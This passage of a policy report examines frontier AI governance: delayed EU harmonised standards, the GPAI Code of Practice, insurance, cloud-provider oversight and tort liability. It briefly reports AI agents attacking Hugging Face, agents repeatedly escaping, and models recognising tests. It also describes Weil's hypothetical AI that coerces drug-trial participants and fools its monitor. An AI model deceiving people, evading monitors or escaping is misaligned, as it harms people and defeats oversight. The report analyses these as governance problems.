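| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Mandate from Congress, January 2021 | Publication, January 2023 | 25 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Start of the project, 2020 | Publication, December 2023 | Roughly 40 |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | AI Act in force, August 2024 | Publication, July 2025 | 11 |
| First European harmonised standard on AI | Commission request, May 2023 | Official citation, October 2026 | 41 |
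| Other European standards in that request | Commission request, May 2023 | Unfinished in October 2026 | More than 41 |
| *For comparison:* California's SB 53 | Introduction, January 2025 | In effect, January 2026 | 12 |
| *For comparison:* New York's RAISE Act | Introduction, March 2025 | In effect, January 2027 | 22 |
| *For comparison:* EU AI Act | Proposal, April 2021 | In force, August 2024 | 39 |

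Only the Code of Practice took less time than California's law, and it had a head start because the AI Act had already set developers' obligations. The code took almost 51 months if counted from the Commission's proposal for the act. NIST's framework also began with a statute, although NIST could have written it without one.

NIST can work much faster under a short deadline. Biden's October 2023 executive order gave it 270 days to adapt its AI Risk Management Framework to generative AI, and it published the result in July 2024, about nine months later.

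### The missed deadlines in Europe

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls a medical device. It states these duties in general terms, for example that a system must be suitably accurate and secure, and leaves the technical detail to standards. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the act became law, and wanted them by April 2025.

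The committee missed that date. A Commission spokesman told Euronews (2025) that the Commission might consider "temporary alternative solutions" to help companies comply. In June 2025 the Commission issued a new request. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, gives the new deadline as August 2025, and slides in a Council of the EU document give it as August 2026, but the committee missed both dates.

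Adam Leon Smith, a standards specialist, blames the delay on the complexity of the work, the standards bodies' limited resources and the need for consensus in an unusually large and diverse committee. CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards* (2025) reports more than 300 experts from 24 countries at one meeting and over 1,000 more in national committees. Some of the act's requirements also had no equivalent in existing international standards. In a later post, Smith described heated disputes over working methods and who could take part.

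The committee couldn't simply reuse ISO/IEC 42001. The European Commission ruled it unsuitable for the AI Act's quality management requirement because the standard and the act have different aims and define "risk" differently. The act is concerned with harm to people, whereas ISO's management standards define risk mainly by its effect on an organisation's objectives, so a company could manage risk well in ISO's sense by insuring itself against lawsuits.

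CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) sets out two shortcuts that the standards bodies agreed on in October 2025. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a standard that did well in its public enquiry could skip the formal vote. If it skipped the vote, the committee would deal with the enquiry's comments only in the next version. Until then, companies might be using a standard with a flaw that someone had already reported.

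The first standard, EN 18286 on quality management, was officially cited in October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). Several others may not arrive until April 2027, and the Commission has been drafting guidance in case they take even longer (CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*).

### How the delay changed the law

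In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, which were due to start applying on 2 August 2026. They would instead start once standards and other support were ready, with a latest possible date. Parliament and the national governments chose fixed dates instead, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. Their choice was probably wise, because the Commission's version would have made the start date of a public law depend partly on how fast a private committee worked.

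Parliament approved the change in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The Council, which represents member governments, gave its final approval by the end of the month (EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026)). The amending law is dated 8 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

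| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems in sensitive areas, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The preamble of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the late standards as a reason for the delay, along with the lack of other guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. The EU passed this law in about eight months, far less time than the committee needed for its first standard.

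Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the AI Act's high-risk requirements excessive and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". If she is right, finished standards will clarify how companies can meet the requirements but won't make them less demanding.

The postponement didn't cover the act's separate duties on general-purpose models, which the Commission gained the power to enforce on schedule in August 2026. Frontier developers did get more time for any products that count as high-risk systems. They also got four extra months, until 2 December 2026, to start marking AI-generated content from systems on the market before 2 August.

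### The Code of Practice

The duties on general-purpose models could start on time partly because they didn't depend on JTC 21. The AI Act allowed a code of practice to be used until standards existed. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote it, with comments from about 1,000 participants, and no national standards body had to vote on it. They began in September 2024 and published the code on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the act's deadline.

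The code's safety and security chapter applies to developers of the most capable models. A company that signs it agrees to test for four main dangers: loss of control over the model, offensive hacking, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It must also decide in advance what level of risk it will accept, secure its model weights, report serious incidents, and give the Commission's AI Office a report on each model. Outside evaluators must also test the model, with some exceptions.

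Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still meet the AI Act's duties and show by other means that it complies. The Commission can fine a developer that breaches those duties up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The code reaches further into frontier development than any other text in the first table, but developers can't be sure how to follow all of it. For example, it calls for a "healthy risk culture", which is hard to check. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) came out more than 15 months after the code and interprets just one of its commitments. That commitment requires a company to say who oversees risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors this work, and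 who provides assurance that it works. The company must also give these people enough money, staff, information and computing power.

Signing the code offers less legal protection than following a harmonised standard. A developer can rely on the code to show that it complies, but the Commission doesn't have to presume compliance. The July 2026 law also removed the Commission's power to formally approve such codes through an implementing act, a binding measure it can adopt without new legislation.

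As of October 2026, the European Commission hadn't asked for harmonised standards on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament. If it had asked that month and the work took as long as EN 18286 did, the first standard would arrive in March 2030.

### American work on frontier models and agents

CSET named the lack of common standards for testing AI as one of two main obstacles for agencies that want to use their existing powers, the other being a shortage of expert staff. NIST and CAISI, the NIST centre that also reviews frontier models, have worked on several:

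- A January 2025 draft on misuse advises developers to predict how someone could use a model in a biological or cyber attack, protect the weights from theft, and release the model only once they have the risk under control.
- A January 2026 draft covers how to run automated benchmark tests on language models and report the results.
- An initiative on AI agents, which CAISI launched in February 2026, covers their security and how they can prove their identity to other systems.
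- NIST is adapting its catalogue of computer-security controls to AI, including single agents and teams of agents.

None of this work binds developers, because NIST doesn't regulate AI companies. The security controls have the clearest route to becoming binding. Federal agencies already have to apply NIST's catalogue to their own systems and often pass its requirements on to contractors, so an agency could do the same with the version for AI agents. Even then, the controls would protect the agency's systems, and a developer could run its own experiments as before.

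The Frontier Model Forum is an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. The forum publishes reports on how its members test models for dangerous biological and hacking skills, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses. A member can ignore the reports without penalty. But if courts or regulators treat the reports as industry best practice, SB 53 would require a developer to explain how its framework takes account of them.

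### Does industry control the committees?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the AI standards. By its earlier count, 55 percent of JTC 21's members came from companies and consultancies. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and to make consultants name their clients.

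These demands matter because harmonised standards form part of EU law, as the EU's highest court ruled in 2016. In 2024 it ruled that the public has an overriding interest in seeing them, but the European Commission argued that this applies only after their official citation. The committee's code of conduct forbids participants from revealing other participants' identities or employers unless those people consent or the official minutes include the information.

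The Commission replied that writing technical rules requires industry expertise and that companies are their main users. It also cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. That share is hard to compare with the campaigners' figure, because an "independent" expert may be a consultant with corporate clients.

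Headcounts also don't measure how much time participants can spend. A large company can pay an engineer to attend meetings for years. The Commission admits that publicly funded consumer, union and small-business groups struggle with the length and cost of the process. The EU gives the main consumer group about €1.37 million a year for all its standards work, most of which is not about AI. Still, a small-business organisation leads the working group that drafts the standards on risk and quality management.

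Companies on the committee may also benefit from delay, now that late standards have helped to postpone a law. There is no good evidence that anyone stalled deliberately, and Smith's reasons could explain the delay on their own. But outsiders can't easily check, because the public has no access to the committee's agendas, minutes or membership (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026).

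The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission properly reviews the standards' substance before approving them. Anjinho encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open. The finding answers the fear that companies can write whatever they like into EU law, but they may still shape the drafts the Commission receives.

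### Is the science of evaluation ready?

A standard test should give the same result whoever runs it, but tests of frontier models often don't, because a model's score can depend heavily on the instructions, tools and number of attempts it gets. A low score may mean that the model lacks a dangerous skill or that the tester didn't try hard enough to bring it out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test may not predict behaviour after release.

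A harmonised standard for frontier models would be hard to write under the Commission's checklist, which requires reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. A fixed test might meet those conditions today and be useless within a year, once developers have trained on similar questions or models have become too capable for it. Companies would still have a legal reason to keep using it.

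Supporters of early standards reply that a standard can specify how to test without requiring a particular test or passing score. NIST's benchmark draft works this way. If every developer reported how many attempts its model had and which tools it could use, outsiders could at least compare the results. Also, if standards wait for the science to mature, each developer chooses its own methods in the meantime, and a court or regulator has little to judge them by.

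This reply is convincing for reporting standards, but a company can document its tests perfectly and still release a dangerous model. Security standards have less of this problem because engineers already know how to check, for example, whether a test computer can reach the internet. Nobody yet knows how to measure reliably whether a model would deceive its developer.

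## Can insurers and cloud providers impose safety conditions on developers?

A company has a much stronger reason to meet a safety standard if it can't buy insurance or rent chips without doing so. Insurers and compute providers can set such terms without a new law, because both are mostly free to choose their customers. So far, insurers have mainly used this freedom to stop covering AI, and compute providers have hardly used it with AI developers.

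### How insurance can govern conduct

An insurer pays when its customer causes an accident, so it has a financial reason to make the customer more careful. It can do this in several ways:

- **Pricing.** It charges risky customers more, or makes them pay the first part of any loss themselves.
- **Audits.** It inspects the customer before and during the policy.
- **Required precautions.** It covers only customers who follow a safety standard.
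- **Refusal.** It declines to cover a customer, or declines to pay a claim if the customer broke the policy's terms.

American fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896 to write safety codes, and state and local governments later turned many of those codes into law. Car insurers paid for crash tests that changed how manufacturers design cars.

Insurers' refusal to cover a company is most powerful when others require proof of insurance. In 2012, the United States and its European allies cut off insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil, and Iran's exports fell sharply because nearly all major oil ports require ships to be insured. Nobody has to show proof of insurance to train or release an AI model, so a developer with billions of dollars from investors can continue without it.

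Insurance can also make a company less careful, since someone else will pay for its mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's precautions outweigh this effect. Trout expects the largest benefit for catastrophes that hurt people other than the company's customers, because those people can't punish a bad product by taking their business elsewhere. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance but didn't fund the research.

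Cyber insurance is the closest precedent, but people disagree about how well it worked. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI site, cites insurers' long security questionnaires and their discounts for good safeguards. The legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity researcher Josephine Wolff found that insurers mostly competed on price, seldom enforced their requirements consistently, and reimbursed ransoms, which arguably helped finance more attacks.

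Insurers can also reduce a customer's legal risk without reducing the danger. After some cyberattacks, insurers supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, to keep the findings from becoming evidence of negligence. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, concedes this but thinks cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan customers' systems continuously and insist on controls such as multi-factor authentication. That change took about 20 years, which is a long time to wait if very capable AI arrives soon.

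### What insurers have done about AI

More than 60 American property and casualty insurers filed to use AI exclusions in 2026, mostly with Verisk's standard wording, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). State insurance commissioners had approved over 80 percent of insurers' requests by April. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, found 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force by August and no state-licensed product to replace the lost cover.

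Insurers that have permission to exclude AI may not use it. AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to use its exclusion. But some exclusions are worded extremely broadly. W.R. Berkley's excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover because the person suing it mentioned AI in the complaint. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

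The Verisk office that writes standard policy wording confirmed in July 2026 that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents. Eleven days later, OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Existing cyber policies may not cover such an attack either, because some define a "user" as an employee or contractor.

A CSIS paper calls insurance the most important de facto regulator of American AI deployment. That seems too strong for 2026, when most older policies still covered AI by default and businesses kept adopting the technology. The nonprofit Fathom, which sponsored the paper, also promotes one of the paper's recommended remedies, state-licensed organisations that would verify AI systems. If insurers do widely exclude AI from coverage, businesses may buy less of it, but an exclusion doesn't require a frontier developer to take any particular precaution.

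### How much cover do frontier developers have?

The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, arranged through the broker Aon, though Semafor notes that people disputed the figure. Even $300 million would be only a fifth of Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and OpenAI faces its own copyright suits as well as the suits by families and states.

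Anthropic had to pay part of that settlement itself. In its October 2026 filing for a share sale, the company said its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (quoted in Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). It also said the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident (reported in EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026).

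Both companies have reportedly considered insuring themselves, which EconoFact describes as setting aside investors' money for lawsuits. A company can also set up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent, as Google and Microsoft have done for other risks. A captive is a poor safety regulator because the company it would supervise owns it.

Developers pass much of the remaining risk to their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. The main exception is intellectual property, where several developers promise to cover customers' legal costs. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) found that some of Anthropic's promises of this general kind have no upper limit. A customer's insurer could in theory push the customer to demand a safer model, but even large companies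 report accepting terms from AI developers that they would refuse from other suppliers, because there are so few frontier models.

Insurers may have more influence through directors' and officers' insurance, which pays when shareholders sue a company's leaders, as Boeing's shareholders did. Anthropic reports in its filing that its costs for this insurance are rising, so a discount for independent safety audits might interest the board.

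### Policies tied to a safety standard

A few insurers offer cover in return for precautions. AIUC insures companies for up to $50 million if they meet AIUC-1, a standard for the safety and reliability of AI agents, and outside evaluators test the agents every quarter. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became a named policyholder in February 2026. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, agrees on a target error rate with the customer and pays if the AI system does worse. Armilla, a specialist AI insurer, offers up to $25 million against failures such as made-up answers.

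Insurers introduced these products, which carry real conditions, without any new law. But the products mostly cover businesses that sell or use AI products. A quarterly test of a customer-service agent won't show whether the developer of the underlying model can contain that model during training, and $50 million in coverage is too little to make a frontier developer accept conditions it dislikes.

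### Why insurers exclude AI instead of supervising it

Insurers set premiums from records of past losses, and they have few such records for AI. The known losses vary enormously. Air Canada had to pay C$812 after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information, while Anthropic's settlement cost well over a million times as much. Insurers also often can't tell which models a customer uses or how, and they can't examine restricted models such as Anthropic's Mythos.

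In October 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, assessed generative AI against nine standard conditions for insuring a risk. It judged that generative AI failed three outright, including those on the largest possible loss and on how much the insurer can find out about the risk, and met only one without difficulty.

Trout considers the lack of data a weak excuse, because every new technology starts without a record of losses and AI is fairly cheap to test. Nuclear insurers had very little data in the 1970s, yet their estimate of one serious incident per 400 years of running a reactor turned out to be roughly right. The US government's estimate at the time was one per 20,000 years. Trout worries more that AI changes so fast that last year's losses may be of little use in predicting next year's.

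Correlated losses are harder to deal with. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 percent chance a year of losing $1 million because of AI. The insurer's average payout is:

1,000 × 0.01 × $1 million = $10 million a year

If the losses are independent, the insurer will almost never pay more than about $20 million in a year. But if all 1,000 companies use the same model and one flaw harms them all at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. Its average payout is the same, but it needs about 50 times as much money in reserve.

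Auditing the 1,000 companies wouldn't help much, because the flaw is in a model that they can't inspect and only the developer can fix. The developer may not be the insurer's customer. This makes excluding AI from coverage much cheaper than supervising it.

The insurance-law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think these fears are exaggerated. They note that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a specialist market to develop, as one did for cyberattacks. They may well be right about ordinary losses like Air Canada's, but a market with a $50 million limit gives much less reason for confidence about catastrophes.

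### Nuclear insurance as a model

Private insurers were also unwilling to cover nuclear power by themselves. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, and has since extended it to 2065. The act makes operators carry insurance, pools the cost of a large accident across the industry, and caps what the operators owe. For a large reactor, the money comes in layers:

| Part of the damage | Who pays | Amount in 2026 |
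|---|---|---|
| First $500 million | The operator's private insurance | $500 million per site |
| Damage above that | Every operator in the industry, after the accident | Up to about $166 million per reactor, or $15.8 billion from 95 reactors |
| Damage above both | No one automatically, though Congress has promised to consider further compensation | No fixed amount |

The total is therefore about $16.3 billion. Operators pay into the industry pool only after an accident, and each can spread its share over several years, at roughly $25 million per reactor per year. Because every operator would have to help pay for another's accident, each has a reason to care how safely the others run their plants.

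Nuclear insurers inspect plants and rate their safety, and the rate of serious incidents has fallen by more than 90%. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also licenses every reactor and can shut one down, so insurance alone doesn't explain the decline. The cap on operators' liability also somewhat weakens their incentive to prevent accidents, since they don't pay for damage above it.

Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer, wants governments to require AI companies to carry liability insurance modeled on the nuclear industry's. A July 2026 report from AIUC, with co-authors from Anthropic, OpenAI and several insurers, sketched a version with about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars.

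The pool would work differently for AI because so few companies could pay into it. If five developers shared a $20 billion pool, each would owe up to $4 billion, about 24 times the maximum for one reactor. That might give them a stronger reason to watch one another, but one accident could also leave several of them short of money. CSIS also points out that a reactor accident happens at a known place, while a flawed model could cause losses at thousands of businesses, so the law would have to define which losses count as one accident.

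Trout recommends limiting the insurance requirement to catastrophes and barring developers from using captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure. He prefers a mutual, an insurer that its customers own together, because no single developer would control it. Developers could form one voluntarily, though those taking the biggest risks would have the most reason to stay out.

Compulsory insurance for the whole industry would need a new statute, as would a cap on what victims can recover. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can demand insurance because federal law makes it a condition of an operating licence, and no equivalent licence exists for AI. Without a new statute, a federal agency could still require insurance from the AI companies it buys from, and state insurance commissioners could reject exclusions as broad as W.R. Berkley's.

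### What cloud providers could do

Cloud providers control something that a developer needs much more than insurance. Lennart Heim and colleagues, in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), proposed four roles for companies that rent out large amounts of computing power:

- **Securing.** The provider protects model weights and its data centres against theft and sabotage.
- **Recording.** It keeps track of who its largest customers are and how much computing power they use, and shares some of this with the government.
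- **Verifying.** It checks whether a customer's account of its work is true, for example whether a training run stayed below a legal threshold.
- **Enforcing.** It limits or cuts off a customer that breaks the rules.

Providers already have much of the information for this in their billing and technical records. The computing power in a training run is roughly:

number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of peak speed achieved × seconds

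A cloud provider can estimate how much computation a customer uses without reading the customer's data or code. For example, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed on 16-bit numbers would reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about a month. Patterns of network traffic and power use can also help the provider distinguish training a model from running one.

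The estimate is more likely to be wrong if a developer splits its work among several providers, since each sees only part of the total. Training has also become harder to recognise. In reinforcement learning, a model produces a huge number of answers and learns from those that score well, so much of the work resembles ordinary use.

Heim and colleagues mostly wanted providers to help governments enforce public rules rather than set their own. The distinction matters because a provider can see that a training run is large but can't tell from its size whether the model will be dangerous.

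### The customer-identification rule

The US government came close to requiring some of this record-keeping. On 19 January 2021, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies identify their foreign customers, mainly to stop hackers from renting servers anonymously. Biden's 2023 AI order added a requirement to report foreign customers' training runs. On 29 January 2024, Commerce proposed a rule covering both requirements.

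Foreign resellers would have had to identify their customers too. The reports would have covered large models that could help with cyberattacks. Commerce could also have restricted or banned certain foreign customers' accounts.

The public comment period closed that April, but Commerce doesn't appear to have issued a final rule by early December 2026. When Trump revoked Biden's AI order, he removed the instruction to collect reports on training runs but left his own 2021 order in place. The November 2026 rule on remote access partly overlaps with the proposed rule, because it requires data centres to find out whether large customers are headquartered in China.

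The 2024 proposal wouldn't have covered OpenAI's or Anthropic's training runs, because both companies are American. But it might have given the government a practical system for identifying large training runs, which Congress or an agency could later have extended to domestic customers.

### When have providers cut off customers?

Cloud companies have cut off customers over their conduct several times. In January 2021, days after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon suspended the social network Parler for failing to remove violent posts. Parler was offline for about a month before returning with another host. That July, Amazon closed accounts linked to NSO Group, an Israeli company whose spyware governments had used against journalists and activists.

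In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli military. The Guardian had reported seven weeks earlier that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. By the time Microsoft acted, the unit had reportedly moved the data elsewhere.

These cases show that providers can act quickly under their ordinary terms of service, and that courts may let them. Parler sued, arguing partly that Amazon wanted to help Parler's rival Twitter, and a judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service. But all three cut-offs followed public scandals over harm that had already happened, and none involved training an AI model. These customers were also far less valuable to their providers than a frontier developer is.

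### Conflicts of interest

The companies best placed to stop a frontier developer usually profit from its growth, compete with it, or both.

| Developer | Where it gets computing power | Why a refusal is unlikely or difficult |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and others | Microsoft owned about 27 percent of OpenAI in October 2025, when OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of its cloud services |
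| Anthropic | Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX | Amazon, Google and Microsoft have invested in Anthropic, while Google and SpaceX sell competing models |
| Google | Mostly its own data centres | No outside provider could stop most of its training |
| Meta | Mostly its own data centres | The same |
| xAI | Its own data centres, now part of SpaceX | The same |

Anthropic depends on suppliers for large amounts of computing power. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*, an investment firm's analysis, puts Anthropic's disclosed agreements with Amazon, Google and SpaceX at about $145 billion in total. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month under a contract that either side can end with 90 days' notice.

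An emergency move away from SpaceX would cost Anthropic an estimated $3 billion to $5 billion, according to PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026). That is roughly a fifth to a third of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, so SpaceX could put a lot of pressure on the company. But SpaceX would give up $15 billion a year by cutting Anthropic off. SpaceX's AI division also competes directly with Anthropic, so even if SpaceX had a good safety reason for doing so, Anthropic could plausibly claim that the real motive was to slow down a rival, and it might sue under antitrust law.

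A cloud provider that owns shares in a developer would lose rental income by stopping a training run, and would also reduce the value of its investment. A disaster could wipe out that investment, which gives the provider some reason to care about safety, but the rental income arrives every month and the disaster might never happen.

Anthropic has limited its partners' influence as shareholders. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of shares, held mainly by "strategic business partners", that generally carries no votes. This makes it harder for partners to press Anthropic either to release a model early or to be cautious, but it doesn't affect their power as suppliers.

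### Has a provider ever refused a training run?

No compute provider is publicly known to have refused or stopped a frontier training run on safety grounds. Cloud contracts are confidential, so a provider could have raised concerns or delayed a run privately. But a refusal that seriously delayed a major model would probably have leaked or appeared in a company's financial filings.

Developers have slowed their own training instead. *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* (Sellers, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model, about two months after OpenAI announced its own pause. Both developers knew how their models behaved from their own tests. A cloud provider wouldn't normally see those results, so it could refuse a training run because of them only if its contract required the developer to share them.

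## Do these measures reach catastrophic risk?

Most of the lawsuits and enforcement cases against AI companies began with an identifiable victim, such as a teenager who died, an author whose books Anthropic had pirated, or Hugging Face. Sceptics can fairly object that after a catastrophe, such as a pandemic or a lasting loss of control over AI, there may be no court to hear a claim and no company able to pay it, so someone has to prevent the harm beforehand. Prevention may have to happen inside the company, because a model can escape, or thieves can steal its weights, before anyone outside knows the model exists.

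### When is the threat of a lawsuit enough?

The Harvard economist Steven Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, gave an influential account of when society should rely on lawsuits and when it should set safety rules. A law journal published the paper in 1984. He identified four things that matter:

| Question | Lawsuits work better if | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who understands the risk? | The company knows more than a regulator would | Developers know most about their own models |
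| Can the company pay? | Its assets cover the harm | Yes for most ordinary harms, no for a catastrophe |
| Will the victims sue? | They can tell who hurt them | Often yes with a chatbot, perhaps not after a biological attack |
| What does the system cost to run? | Accidents are rare, so courts have little to do | Cheap until a disaster happens |

In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), he put the second and third questions into a formula. A company that faces only lawsuits chooses the amount of care that minimises:

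x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here x is what the company spends on care, p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of care, q is the chance that the victims sue, h is the harm, and y is the most the company can pay. Society would want the company to minimise x + p(x) × h instead. The two formulas are equal only if victims always sue and the company can pay in full; otherwise, the company takes too little care.

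Shavell found that safety rules and lawsuits often work best together, because a rule sets a minimum level of care and the threat of a suit leads the riskiest companies to exceed it. But if companies can pay for only a small enough share of the harm, the threat no longer leads any of them to exceed the minimum. If a company worth $500 billion caused a pandemic as costly as Covid ($16 trillion), it could pay for about 3 percent of the harm.

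*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets. The utility might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because it can lose only its $100 million. It also has less reason to buy insurance, since much of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on its victims.

The same problem arises with a frontier developer. Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs a 1 percent risk of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company can lose only what it is worth, so its expected liability is 1 percent of $500 billion, or $5 billion. The other $5 billion is left out of its costs. The gap is probably larger, because much of a developer's value is expected future profit, which a disaster would wipe out before any victim could collect.

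Shavell showed that negligence law suffers less from this problem than strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Suppose a $4 billion precaution would halve the risk to 0.5 percent, saving society $5 billion. Under strict liability, the precaution saves the company only $2.5 billion, less than it costs. Under negligence, a company that has taken reasonable care owes nothing, so the same precaution saves it the $5 billion it would otherwise expect to pay in damages. This works only if a court can identify the precaution the company should have taken, and for frontier AI often nobody knows what that is.

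### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro, thinks courts could make AI companies pay for the risk of catastrophes that haven't happened. He first proposed this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, an article due out under a new title in 2027. When an AI system causes a lesser harm in a way that suggests the harm could easily have been far worse, the company would pay punitive damages for the larger risk it took. Courts would impose these damages before a catastrophe, which could leave the company unable to pay.

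In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and deceives or coerces people into taking part because it can't recruit enough of them honestly. It also fools the weaker AI system meant to monitor it. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. If a jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm from that risk is $2 billion. Divided among the participants, that would give each of them $20 million in punitive damages.

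This example leaves out the chance that the lesser incident never happens. Take the $500 billion company again, and suppose its 1 percent risk of catastrophe comes with a 10 percent chance of a revealing smaller incident. For the company to expect to pay the missing $5 billion, the award has to be:

$5 billion ÷ 10 percent = $50 billion

The full formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, a forum post by Weil, does include this step. A plaintiff's punitive damages are:

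N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the expected harm that would be too large for anyone to collect damages for. CP is the plaintiff's own loss, and CT is the total collectable harm the company should have expected. If the smaller incident had a 10 percent chance of happening and caused $100 million of harm, CT is $10 million, and CP ÷ CT adds up to 10 across all the plaintiffs.

The last part of the formula adjusts for whether preventing the small harm would also have prevented the large one. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1. If they reduce the catastrophic risk by only a tenth, EP is 0.2. EA is the average across all the collectable harms. Without this adjustment, a company might pay heavily for an embarrassing mistake that had little to do with catastrophe.

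### Would the courts allow it?

A $50 billion award for $100 million of harm is a ratio of 500 to 1. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few awards above a single-digit ratio would satisfy due process. Due process also requires fair notice of how severe a punishment could be. A 9 to 1 ratio would limit the award to $900 million, and the company would expect to pay $90 million for a risk that should cost it $5 billion.

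The Court has already rejected a ratio of 500 to 1. In 1996 it threw out a $2 million award against BMW for selling a repainted car as new, when the buyer had lost $4,000. Lawyers expect much smaller ratios to fail too. When a jury awarded a dismissed employee $5 million in punitive damages on top of $75,000, or about 67 to 1, the Ohio Employer Law Blog (2026) predicted that the award "will never last".

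The doctrine also requires plaintiffs to prove that the company acted with malice or recklessness. Weil thinks they could seldom do this in AI cases. It may have become somewhat easier since he wrote, because a company can less easily claim surprise after its AI agents have repeatedly escaped.

Weil answers that these limits don't fit the purpose of punitive damages. He thinks punitive damages exist mainly because ordinary damages sometimes deter too little, which can happen even when a company wasn't malicious. He also points out that some precedents support high ratios. But he concedes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his article, that no precedent bases punitive damages on risks that never came about.

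That concession may go slightly too far. In 1993 the Supreme Court upheld an award 526 times the actual damages in a dispute over oil and gas rights, partly because the losing company's scheme could have done far more harm if it had worked. But in a 2007 tobacco case the Court said this meant potential harm to the plaintiff, and nearly all the victims of an AI catastrophe would be people outside the case.

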